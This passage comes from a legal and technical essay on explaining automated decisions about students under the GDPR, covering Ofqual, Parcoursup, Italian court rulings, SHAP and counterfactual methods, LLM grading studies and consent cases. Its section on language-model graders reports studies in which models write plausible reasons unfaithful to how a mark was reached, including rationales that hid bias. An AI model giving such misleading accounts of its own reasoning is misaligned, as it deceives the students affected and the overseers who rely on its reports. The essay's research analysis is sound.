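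A student could learn from these documents exactly how the system worked. To explain her own grade, she also needed to know her rank and how many of each grade her school had been allotted, neither of which was in the report. With that information, the explanation was short, true and easy to understand. If her school had been allotted seven grades of A or better and she ranked eighth, she got a B. One place higher would have meant an A. Few automated results are this explainable, but that did not help the system, because the explanation showed that her grade depended on how other people had done at her school in earlier years.

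The legal argument was about human involvement. According to the Ofqual statement, the grades were "not based solely on automated processing", because teachers supplied the grades and rankings, and exam board officers checked the results before signing them off. The ICO repeated this position in a comment reported by Computer Weekly, and advised worried students to contact their exam board first. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Potential data protection challenges to A level results*, saw a contradiction between this position and Ofqual's reference to "automated elements". The contradiction is weak, because a process can have automated elements without being solely automated.

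The better objection is that, at a large school, no human decided what grade an individual student should get. The teachers knew the students' work, but they ranked the students before the model ran and could not change a grade afterwards. The exam board officers could reject a set of results, but they looked at subjects and sometimes schools, not at individual students' work. A teacher who ranks students supplies an input and does not decide the output, even if, as Ofqual can reply, the ranking was a real human judgement and moving a student up one place could change her grade. A grade is an evaluation of a student whatever it is calculated from, so Ofqual's further point, that it profiled schools and not candidates, is no more convincing.

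No court settled the question. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual dropped the calculated grades, and students kept the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, as Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* records. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) introduces three evaluations that the regulator released in December. Schools assessed their own students again in 2021, and ordinary summer exams returned in 2022. In 2025, examiners fulfilled around 73,000 marking contracts (Ofqual, 2025).

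### Parcoursup

In France, students apply for the first year of higher education through Parcoursup, a national platform the government introduced in 2018. It replaced a system under which nearly 170 courses had selected applicants by lottery, according to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

Parcoursup works in two stages. For each course, a committee of teachers ranks the applicants, and it may use a program to sort them first. The national software then adjusts the rankings for quotas, such as those for scholarship holders, and sends out offers from the top of each list. When someone turns an offer down, the next person gets it. The ministry published the source code for the national stage in 2018, but the committees' own programs and weightings stayed confidential.

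*Enslaving the Algorithm* examines a right to an explanation that French administrative law has given people since 2017 and that is in some ways stronger than the GDPR's. Anyone who receives an individual decision based on an algorithm can ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case, even if an official took the final decision. Parliament therefore had to exempt the Parcoursup committees to keep their deliberations secret. Rejected applicants could ask only for the criteria and the educational reasons for the decision. In March 2018, however, the CNIL took the view that the exemption did not affect the transparency rules in data protection law. Opponents of the exemption cited this view in an amendment before the Assemblée nationale.

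The student union UNEF asked the University of La Réunion for the local procedures and their source code. The university did not answer, and a court treated its silence as a lawful refusal. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, referred the matter to the Constitutional Council in *CE, 15 janv. 2020, req. n° 433296* (2020).

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. But it upheld the exemption, provided that each institution publishes, once the national procedure is over, the criteria it used to examine applications and the extent to which it used algorithms.

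Both sides claimed victory after the Conseil constitutionnel's ruling. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) welcomed the end of opacity and claimed that institutions would have to disclose their algorithms. *Parcoursup : Le Conseil constitutionnel confirme la constitutionnalité du dispositif Parcoursup* (2020), from the higher education ministry (MESRI), presented the ruling as an endorsement of the system. The ministry's account was closer to the text of the ruling. AFP's *Parcoursup* (2020) correctly reported that institutions had to publish their criteria and specify whether they used algorithms, which does not require them to disclose the code. UNEF won process transparency, but it had asked for the means of explaining individual rankings.

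An applicant can therefore explain only part of her result precisely. If a course ranked her 412th and made offers only down to rank 380, the published code explains why she got no offer, but not why she was ranked 412th. She can ask the committee for its reasons, and she can later read in the course's report that it considered grades, motivation and the school's opinion. But she can't reconstruct her rank from that information, and the report is published only after the places are filled.

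The Constitutional Council also found that the examination of applications was not entirely automated, a point the ministry stressed in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The finding concerned what the law requires of the committees. A committee that approved its program's ranking without opening the files would break that law, and probably Article 22 as well, but outsiders could hardly tell this from a list of criteria.

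The ministry has since provided courses with templates and training for the public reports, according to another reply in the Assemblée nationale. Since 2023, the course pages on Parcoursup have shown the approximate weight of each group of criteria before students apply. These weights are more useful to students than a report in the autumn, but they are still not enough to explain one applicant's place on the list.

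### The assignment of Italian teachers

Italy's case concerns teachers, who are also data subjects. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry hired and transferred large numbers of teachers and used a program to assign them to posts according to their scores and preferences. The ministry did not explain why some experienced teachers ended up in distant provinces, or in types of school where they had never taught, while colleagues with lower scores got posts closer to home.

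The program followed rules written by people and used no machine learning, so it was explainable in principle. In 2017 the regional administrative court of Lazio ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. Even with the code, a teacher in Milan who had asked for Naples could not see what had gone wrong without the scores and preferences of everyone who had competed for the same posts. The same applies to the English grades and the Parcoursup rankings, because when a system shares out a limited supply, a full explanation of one person's result includes other people's data.

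The Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in April 2019. It accepted that the state may use algorithms for such work, but it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which must be knowable like any other. The administration must be able to show who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, what it prioritises and which data it uses. It must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens can understand it and judges can review it. These requirements begin with process transparency and end with explainability, and the court imposed all of them. The procedure was defective simply because nobody could understand how the ministry had distributed the posts.

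The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) went further and drew on the GDPR. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarises its three principles. People have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A decision that significantly affects them must not rest on the algorithm alone. The administration must use suitable mathematical methods and prevent discrimination. Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, treats these principles as the second phase of the Italian case law, after an earlier one about whether an algorithm was more than a mere tool. The court also rejected the software makers' interest in confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies the state with tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The CJEU later took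 a more cautious approach, in which an authority or court weighs trade secrets case by case.

The rulings helped an individual teacher more than a disclosure would have. She did not have to prove that the program had made a mistake, which she could not have done without the data. It was enough that the ministry failed to show why someone with her score had not got the post. Ofqual could have explained its results by pointing to its ranking and its supply of grades, so the Italian approach, which protects people against unexplained results, does not protect them against bad results that are well explained.

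The three principles have since entered Italian legislation. The 2023 public procurement code applies them to automated tendering. An AI law of September 2025 requires public bodies to ensure that people can find out how their AI systems work and that the systems' use is traceable, and it leaves the decision to a human official. The education ministry has used another program to fill temporary teaching posts since 2021, and teachers have also gone to court over it.

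## What explanation methods can say about a student's result

Since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, a university that owes a rejected applicant an explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The university can put a short formula into words, but if its program is a neural network, someone has to reconstruct the reasons from the network's behaviour. The available methods for doing this give different kinds of explanation.

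### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly. Suppose a scholarship program gives each applicant three marks out of 100: A for school grades, B for an entrance test and C for an interview. It combines them into a score,

0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C,

and awards a scholarship to everyone who reaches 60. A student with 50 for her grades, 70 in the test and 60 in the interview scores 25 + 21 + 12 = 58 and gets nothing.

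The university could write to her: "Your school grades count for half of the score, the test for 30% and the interview for 20%. Your marks of 50, 70 and 60 gave you 58 points, and you needed 60." This explanation easily meets the Court's standard. It is short, she can check it with a calculator, and it describes the actual calculation.

Some models are readable but too complex to explain in two sentences. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes marking models that use 108 measurable features of a text, 53 of them grammatical. An expert can inspect every feature, but a letter listing all 108 would help a student no more than the complex formula that the Court rejected. Each aspect of the essay, such as syntax or vocabulary, has its own model, so a school could at least tell her where she lost the most marks. To explain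 a low mark for syntax, the school would have to choose a few grammatical features, and a careless choice could mislead her.

### Feature attribution

Researchers often study a neural network from outside, by changing the inputs and watching the output. Feature attribution is a way of summing up what they find, giving each input a share of the responsibility for the result. SHAP, a very widely used method, takes its shares from the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who produced them. In SHAP, the inputs take the place of the people. The share of input i is

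φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the student's own values and all the others have baseline values, such as those of the average applicant. The second bracket is the change in the score when the student's value for i replaces the baseline value. This change can depend on which other inputs already have the student's values, so the formula averages it over all possible orders of replacing the inputs. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The shares of all the inputs add up to the difference between the student's score and the baseline's.

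In the scholarship example, the order makes no difference because the formula is a weighted sum. Each share is the weight multiplied by the student's distance from the average applicant, who scores 66.

| Input | Weight | Student | Average applicant | Attribution | Extra marks that would have sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: school grades | 0.5 | 50 | 64 | −7 | 4 |
| B: entrance test | 0.3 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
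| C: interview | 0.2 | 60 | 65 | −1 | 10 |
| Score | | 58 | 66 | −8 | |

The attributions correctly show that her grades account for most of the gap between her and the average applicant. But she missed the scholarship because she was two points short of the pass mark of 60, which the attributions don't include. The zero for the entrance test means only that she did as well on it as the average applicant. It is even easier to misread, because it seems to show that the test played no part in her result. In fact, the test supplied 21 of her 58 points, and seven more marks on it would have won her the scholarship.

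Three inputs give eight sets to try. A model with 400 inputs has more sets than any computer could work through, so SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of sets. One common version replaces the inputs left out of a set with random values from other students' data. This can produce combinations that no real student would have, such as many hours of video watched in a week without a log-in.

Attribution alone is a weak account of what the university applied. The comparison with an average applicant was made by whoever wrote the explanation, not by the program. The numbers become more useful if the university also states the baseline and the pass mark, but for this formula the two-sentence letter is better in every respect. Attribution matters mainly where no such letter is possible, and there the university has only an estimate.

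### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the student's data that would have led to a different result. In the example, four more marks for school grades would have been enough, and so would ten more in the interview. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the search for such statements as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

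The student's data are x, the altered data x′, the model f and the desired result y′. The squared term is large if the altered data still miss the desired result, and d measures how far the altered data are from her own. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the search program finds the smallest total for a given λ, then raises λ until the altered data come close enough to the desired result. The search finds a small change that works, and it does not require anyone to understand the network.

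The recommended change depends on how the method measures the size of a change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell preferred to divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and then add up the results. Suppose applicants typically differ by 5 marks in their grades, 10 in the test and 20 in the interview. Four more marks for grades then count as 4/5 = 0.8, the change in the test as about 0.7 and ten more marks in the interview as 10/20 = 0.5, so the method recommends improving the interview. If it counted only marks, it would recommend improving the grades. Both explanations are true, but they would lead the student to plan her next attempt differently. A later method, DiCE, reduces this problem by producing several counterfactuals at once and favouring those that differ from one another.

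The Court thought that such a statement could be enough in CK's case. Anyone with access to the program can check the statement by rerunning the program with 54 instead of 50. To show which data the program used, a university should also list the inputs and the pass mark, which takes one more sentence when there are three inputs.

### When inputs work together

The two methods can produce much more confusing results when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a different scholarship requires at least 60 in both A and B, and a student has 50 in each. The baseline is an applicant with 70 in each, who passes. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

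If we first replace the baseline's value of A with the student's, the result drops from 1 to 0, and replacing B afterwards changes nothing, so A gets −1 and B gets 0. If we replace B first, B gets −1 and A gets 0. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each input gets −1/2.

This is a fair division of the blame, but it is bad advice. A student who reads that her grades and her test were equally responsible might spend the summer raising her test mark to 75 and still fail, because raising one mark alone doesn't change the result. A counterfactual would prevent this mistake, since it shows that she needed ten more marks in both. But it doesn't show that a 90 in one cannot make up for a 55 in the other. For that she needs the rule, "if A and B are both at least 60, you pass". *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes this as the advantage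 of rule-based explanations, which state the dividing line openly, while readers of an example have to work it out.

A university that wrote the rule itself fully meets the Court's standard by quoting it. But a rule that software has inferred from a network's behaviour on data close to one student's is another estimate, and the network may follow a different rule for a student whose marks differ by a few.

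### Explainers compared on student data

Researchers have no known formula for checking explanations of real systems, so they have compared the methods with one another. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) used records from five online courses that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran between 2013 and 2015. They removed students who were already almost certain to fail after two weeks, which left 19,805. For each course, they trained a neural network to predict who would pass, using 42 measures of weekly behaviour such as time spent on problems or the share of videos replayed. They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed.

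They tested five explainers: two versions of SHAP, DiCE, LIME and CEM. LIME changes a student's data slightly many times, records the network's predictions and fits a simple model to them. That model's weights serve as the explanation. CEM looks for the features that must be present or absent for the prediction to stay the same.

The choice of explainer affected the results more than the choice of course. In a plot of the importance scores, the points clustered by method. The two versions of SHAP nearly coincided and DiCE was fairly close to them, but CEM was further away and LIME was far from everything else. In the course examined most closely, LIME gave no weight to the first weeks and concentrated on a few features in the second half, while CEM also gave weight to early behaviour.

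Some disagreement is expected, because attributions and counterfactuals explain different things and the researchers converted them all into importance scores without a plus or minus sign. But this cannot explain all of the disagreement, because LIME and SHAP both produce attributions and they disagreed more than SHAP and DiCE did. A university could therefore send a student a different explanation just by changing its explanation software, even with the same network and data.

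The study could not establish which explainer was right. In one course, the researchers knew which earlier weeks prepared students for later ones, and they checked whether the explainers picked out those weeks. The three methods they tested partly did so for the week 5 assignment, but LIME missed the preparatory weeks for week 9. A network can predict marks well without relying on the structure of the curriculum, so an explainer that misses that structure may still be describing the network correctly.

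*The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023) cites these disagreements between explainers as a reason to build networks that are interpretable from the start. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) keeps the after-the-fact explainers and uses a language model to turn their output into advice for students. One of its explainers, MC-LIME, changes single features, then pairs and so on until the prediction flips, which would solve the puzzle of the two marks of 50. *KTCF* (2026) extends counterfactuals to programs that estimate what a pupil has mastered, and still describes their use in education as relatively underexplored. Better wording makes an explanation easier to understand, but it cannot show which of two conflicting explainers described the network correctly. That question would not arise with the interpretable networks proposed in 2023.

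### What legal experts made of them

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked specialists in data protection law to judge such explanations. They contacted about thirty, received nine usable questionnaires, and then held six interviews of about half an hour. Each participant imagined being the legal consultant of a bank whose program had refused loans to two customers, one correctly and one by mistake. The participants saw three kinds of explanation for each refusal. One kind, LORE, consists of the rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to acceptance.

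| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Main verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over all customers | 9 | Did not help customers to understand, check or contest the decision |
| SHAP, for one customer | 8 | Opinion evenly split on contesting; inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
| DiCE | 6 | A small majority found it suitable for contesting; inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
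| LORE | 4 | Too little about the reasons; opinion evenly split on clarity |

Even the experts had trouble with the material. One found the charts unclear despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject. The experts preferred explanations of the individual case to general ones, though several wanted both, and they asked for plain text alongside the charts. Two argued strongly for a justification, which would explain why the decision was legitimate as well as how the program had reached it.

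These methods cannot meet that last request. The rejected scholarship applicant may want to argue that the interview puts second-language speakers at a disadvantage. Neither an attribution of −1 nor the fact that she needed ten more marks helps her make that argument.

Nine experts are too few to rank the methods, and State and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise. They also designed the study before the Court's judgment, so the experts were not applying its test. Still, if lawyers who specialise in the subject cannot follow a SHAP chart, a university can hardly treat one as an "intelligible" explanation for an eighteen-year-old.

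### When the university chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, reject after-the-fact explanations where the parties' interests conflict. They argue that a model has only a coarse and incomplete picture of the world, and that even within that picture there is no single correct explanation. A provider that wants to avoid challenges can therefore use an accurate model and choose explanations that nobody can contest.

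The scholarship example shows how easy this is. Suppose the university expects complaints about its interviews, so it changes its baseline from the average applicant to the average rejected applicant, whose interview mark is 60. The student also got 60, so her attribution for the interview changes from −1 to 0. The interview disappears from the explanation, even though every number in the letter is correct.

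State and colleagues reply that such risks are a reason to use explanations carefully, not to abandon them, and that research and regulation may reduce the risks. Their study cannot support this reply because they assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. A more practical answer is to take the choice away from the university by having a ministry or supervisory authority prescribe the method and the baseline for all institutions before anyone sees the results. Counterfactuals are also harder to manipulate, since the authority can test each one by rerunning the program. A university could still select the least embarrassing of several true statements, for instance by always mentioning grades and never postcodes.

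These answers work only if someone other than the university has access to the model. A student who has only the letter cannot tell a convenient baseline from a reasonable one, and the objection by Bordt and colleagues is hard to answer in her case.

### The reasons that language models write

A language model that marks essays can explain its marks in fluent prose, which is far easier to understand than a chart. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right and faithful if it identifies what influenced the result. An explanation must be faithful to satisfy the words "actually applied".

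In some systems, the written reasons cannot have produced the mark because the mark came first. The open-source marking program in *ArguLens* (2026) predicts a score and then passes it to a language model that writes the feedback. That model also receives the essay and 14 measurements of the text, labelled low, medium or high, but the scoring does not use those labels. The comments are meant to help a student improve, and may well do so, but they describe her essay, not how it was scored. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) contains a prompt that gives a model the correct mark for an essay and tells it that its role is "solely to justify the given classification". A marking model trained on such texts learns to write justifications that fit a mark, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it.

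Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how similar the models' and human raters' reasons were as texts. Checking for this similarity is not enough, because a model could write exactly what an examiner would have written and still have based its mark on something else.

A better test is to change something in a student's answer that should not affect the mark and see whether the mark changes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote model answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in the style of a non-native speaker. Two open language models then marked all the versions out of 10, after being told to ignore grammar, style and informal wording.

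In maths and programming, the marks barely changed. In essays, informal language lowered the mark by 1.90 points with one model and 1.20 with the other, and non-native phrasing lowered it by 1.35 and 0.90. If a university told a student that the program had marked only her content, it would be describing the program's instructions accurately but probably not what the program did. This is uncertain because content and style are hard to separate in an essay, and the study does not show that human examiners would have given all the versions the same mark.

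Not every system reacts this way, so a university has to test the particular program it uses. Padding did not affect the scorer tested in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), and spelling mistakes had a noticeable effect only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Human marks can also correlate with features that examiners seldom give as reasons. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), the correlation between an essay's length and its mark was 0.73 for human raters and typically 0.42 for language models, although longer essays may simply be better.

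The prompt given to a language model is also part of the grading procedure. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a computer science exam taken by 570 students. The best setup differed from the human marks by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, less than the 2.61 points by which two human graders differed from each other. But when the researchers added a short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader, 14 of 17 open models were off by 8 points or more, and three of those stopped grading. If a university uses such an instruction, an explanation that leaves it out omits something that may have decided the mark.

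In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the mark schemes for biology questions so that they could calculate exactly how much each mark should move. They compared the calculated change with the actual one as a ratio, where 1 means the model followed the new scheme exactly. When they shifted the mark bands, an ordinary open model missed the correct ratio by only 0.09 on average. When they rescaled the total number of points, it missed by 0.73, and even the best specially trained version missed by 0.50. The models seem to have marked partly on a scale other than the one they were given.

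*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for judging answers in health conversations and found a more drastic result. The model reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. A model that reaches the same verdict under opposite criteria can hardly be applying them. These were short science answers and medical conversations, so the figures may not hold for essays, but essay criteria are usually vaguer and harder to follow.

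**Looking inside the model.** Universities often want a mark broken down by criterion, such as grammar and vocabulary. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined whether language models treat these criteria separately. They took good answers from a Taiwanese English test and made versions that were worse on only one criterion. They compared a model's internal activity for the two versions and found a pattern associated with each criterion. They then strengthened one pattern at a time while the model marked a worsened answer. If the criteria worked separately, strengthening the grammar pattern should help answers with bad grammar most.

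Across 25 models, strengthening the matching pattern raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than strengthening a mismatched one, about 2% of the total effect. The result was much the same for the seven models that agreed best with human raters. A breakdown by criterion from such a model may therefore be a single overall judgement under several names. The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so commercial marking programs could behave differently. Human examiners are also known to let a general impression influence each separate mark, and the models may have learned this from people.

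Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, came closest to checking a model's own explanation of its rating. Nine language models rated the quality of teachers' feedback in transcripts of maths lessons on a scale from 1 to 7, and each listed the ten most influential sentences. The researchers deleted these sentences one by one and had the model rate the transcript again. For comparison, they trained eight smaller networks to do the rating and used SHAP to select the sentences.

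The two methods had only one or two of the ten sentences in common. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but their figures for each model's own explanations show little difference. Each deletion changed the rating by an average of about 0.018 points with SHAP and 0.017 with the language models' own choices. The trained networks were also no more accurate than guessing the same middling rating every time, so there was little for SHAP to explain. SHAP had a clearer advantage when the researchers used one model's sentences to test another model, but that doesn't help a student, who needs to know about the model that marked her.

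The largest language model's choices were not arbitrary either. Deleting the sentences it had selected changed the rating by 0.039 points per sentence, while deleting random sentences of similar length had almost no effect. For another model, the difference between the two kinds of deletion was negligible.

Whether a model records its evidence before it gives a score seems to matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare summaries, and attached true, false or meaningless labels to the same texts. The labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations, but much less when the model first had to write down its evidence for each criterion, could not change it afterwards, and scored the summaries from those notes alone. A marking program could work the same way, although its notes can still leave out whatever influenced the mark.

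On this evidence, a university that sends a student only the model's own reasons cannot show that it has met the Court's standard. The reasons are concise and intelligible and may be true, but the university has the burden of proof. Most of these studies used open models, many of them small. Stronger models may give more faithful reasons, but the university would have to test that. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) offers a method that would suit essays. It changes one element of the input at a time, measures how much each change affects the answer, and compares the influential elements with those that the explanation mentions. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the method found explanations that hid the bias.

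Test providers can also limit how much needs explaining. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into sub-skills and lets a language model's rating affect only one of them. The provider can then state how much each sub-skill contributed to the total, much as the university did in its letter about the scholarship. A low rating from the model is still as hard to explain, but it affects a smaller part of the mark, and the provider knows how large that part is.

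## Consent, and why it seldom works in education

A university that cannot explain why a program gave an essay 41% might try to protect itself by asking students to agree to automated marking in advance. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases for using personal data, though many people believe it is always required. Explicit consent is only one of three grounds for an automated decision. Schools and universities can do most of their work without consent, and the consent they do get is often invalid.

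### The public task

The usual legal basis in public education, a task in the public interest, needs support in EU or national law. In *AI in educational settings and data protection concerns*, Cyndecka describes a Norwegian project that analysed pupils' learning data in 2021 and 2022. As the project's data protection expert, she had to look for a legal basis in the GDPR and a supplementary one in Norway's education act. The internal rules of the Università della Valle d'Aosta (2019) expressly exempt processing for its institutional purposes from consent if another basis, such as the public task, applies.

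For the student, the legal basis determines how she can stop the processing.

| | Consent | Public task |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The university needs her agreement first. | The university may start without asking her. |
| Stopping it | She can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. | She can object on grounds relating to her particular situation (Article 21). |
| The university's answer | It must stop. | It must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. |
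| Taking her data elsewhere | She can get the data she provided in a reusable format. | She has no such right. |

Suppose a student works nights and logs in to the learning platform at three in the morning, which raises her dropout score. She can object that the score is wrong because her job explains the late logins. The university then has to justify the scoring in her case, and until it does, she can demand that it stop using the data (Article 18). A student who only dislikes being scored has a weaker objection, although her dislike would be enough to stop the scoring if it relied on her consent.

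Some universities confuse consent with public task as a legal basis. In a notice about online exams, the University of Milan (2023) told students that the legal basis was "consent (Art. 6(1)(e) of the GDPR)", but that article covers public tasks. A student who reads this cannot tell whether she can simply withdraw consent or must give reasons for objecting.

### The conditions for valid consent

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Together with Article 7 and the recitals, it sets these conditions:

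- The person has a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it.
- She agrees to a particular purpose, and can agree to one purpose without accepting the others.
- She knows at least who the controller is and what it wants the data for.
- She makes a statement or takes some other clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.
- She can withdraw at any time, as easily as she consented.

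The controller must prove that it obtained consent. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether the controller made a service conditional on consent to processing the service did not need.

Explicit consent is necessary for automated decisions and is one of the exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data in Article 9. The GDPR does not define "explicit", but the EDPB takes it to mean an express statement, for example in a signed form. A student probably makes such a statement if she ticks a box next to the sentence "I agree that a program will mark my essay and that no examiner will read it", but she does not make one by starting the exam after seeing a notice.

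Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. A student who agreed to automated marking and then got 41% cannot cancel the mark by withdrawing her consent, so she has to contest it.

### What the age rules leave out

Under Article 8, a child under 16 cannot consent alone, but member states may lower this age to 13, as Sweden has done. For a younger child, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the controller must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has done so.

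Article 8 applies only to online services offered directly to a child, and only if the controller relies on consent. It covers a language app that a twelve-year-old downloads at home, but not a paper consent form for a school trial, and it hardly fits a program that the school chooses and requires pupils to use in class. In those cases, who can consent depends on national law on parental authority. Article 8 also doesn't set the age at which pupils can request their data or object to a score. Cyndecka calls the GDPR "rather disappointing" on the protection of minors.

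Nor does a parent's signature make consent free. Parents may also worry about how the school will treat their child if they refuse.

### Power over the student: Skellefteå

The argument that students cannot consent freely has three premises: the school has power over them, they lose something by refusing, and they have no equivalent alternative. A hypothetical case can test how much each premise proves. A school offers a vocabulary program for voluntary practice, and the program records a student's mistakes to choose the next words. Students who don't want this can practise the same words from a booklet, and teachers never find out who uses which.

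Recital 43 supports the premise about power. It advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. But the school also has power over the pupils who use the vocabulary program, and it is hard to see why their consent should be invalid. In July 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about Facebook that a company's dominant position does not by itself rule out valid consent, though it is an important factor. An imbalance of power is therefore a reason to doubt that consent is valid, but is not enough to invalidate it.

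In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority examined a facial recognition trial at an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, a town in the north of the country. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered the classroom, and software compared the pictures with facial images the school had registered beforehand. The school board believed that taking attendance used up ten minutes of every lesson and that the system would save the school 17,280 hours a year. It kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. The pupils' guardians had given explicit consent, and anyone who didn't want to take part could have their attendance recorded in the usual way.

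Although the pupils thus had an alternative, the authority found their consent invalid. Datainspektionen reasoned in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019) that pupils depend on the school for their grades, student finance and education, and so for their future work or studies. It accepted that consent might be suitable for school photographs, an example from a government inquiry. But recording attendance is a legal duty of the school and has important consequences for the pupil, and the authority described it as a one-sided control measure.

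At one point the decision goes further and rules out free consent in all school activities, which cannot be right if photographs are an exception. The narrower reasoning is more convincing: consent is invalid when a school asks for it in a matter where it is exercising authority over the pupil. This covers attendance checks, marking and exam supervision, but not voluntary vocabulary practice.

The school board also relied on its public task. Datainspektionen agreed that this covers ordinary attendance records but found no law that expressly allowed the school to use sensitive data for this purpose. It also considered facial recognition disproportionate, because a school can check attendance in less intrusive ways. Even valid consent would not have solved that problem, since data minimisation applies whatever the legal basis. The board had not carried out a proper impact assessment either,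 and the GDPR does not exempt pilot projects.

The fine was 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), and the maximum was 10 million kronor. The authority treated the short trial and the small number of pupils as mitigating circumstances. It was the authority's first fine under the GDPR, according to its English statement, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (IMY, 2019). The Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the fine in 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary (MLex, *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school*, 2021).

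### The cost of refusing: Bocconi

Bocconi University, a private university in Milan, monitored written exams during the pandemic with software from the American company Respondus. The law firm Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian University Bocconi for unlawful processing* describes the software's two parts. The first prevented students from opening web pages or copying text, and photographed each student and her identity document. The second analysed the video and data such as keystrokes and the time spent on answers. It flagged suspicious behaviour and ranked the recordings by how urgently someone should review them. The professor then judged whether the student had done anything wrong.

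The university relied on the students' explicit consent. Students who refused could take the exam in person, on terms to be agreed with the professor. After a student complained, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, decided in September 2021 that students had not consented freely, because taking the exam in person exposed them to a health risk and they might fear negative consequences if they refused.

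The second of these reasons will still apply after the pandemic. A student who has to negotiate with the person who will mark her exam reveals that she objects to being monitored, and she may worry that the marker will wonder why. Pupils who choose the vocabulary booklet avoid this because their teachers don't know what they chose. If a class list showed who had refused the program, pupils' consent would be more doubtful, even if no teacher ever held a refusal against anyone.

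The Garante also argued more broadly that universities, public or private, perform a task in the public interest because they award degrees with legal value, and so must base this processing on that task rather than on consent. This argument is less persuasive, because Article 6(1) requires at least one legal basis and does not forbid a public body to use consent. Under the EDPB's guidelines, other bases are only more appropriate in principle. But the Garante did not need the broader argument, because the consent at Bocconi was not freely given.

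The authority fined Bocconi €200,000 and banned it from further processing students' biometric data, profiling them in this way or sending such data to the United States. The fine also covered vague information, excessive storage and an inadequate impact assessment. It was later reduced to €150,000, according to *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), a guide from Constructor Tech, which sells educational technology.

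The case also went to Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione. Its *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024) held that this type of monitoring involves biometric data if the software analyses a person's features or behaviour and produces a video or photo that allows or confirms their identification, even if a human checks the result afterwards. Article 9 therefore applies to such monitoring even when a professor's careful review keeps a finding of cheating outside Article 22.

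In its exam notice of November 2025, Bocconi University (2025) relies on its public task as the legal basis for processing personal data. The notice still lists the Respondus browser, now for written exams that students take on their own devices in the classroom.

### The equivalent alternative: eCampus

In January 2026, the Garante rejected the further argument that a student who dislikes an online university's methods can enrol somewhere else. The case concerned eCampus, an Italian online university with almost 50,000 students.

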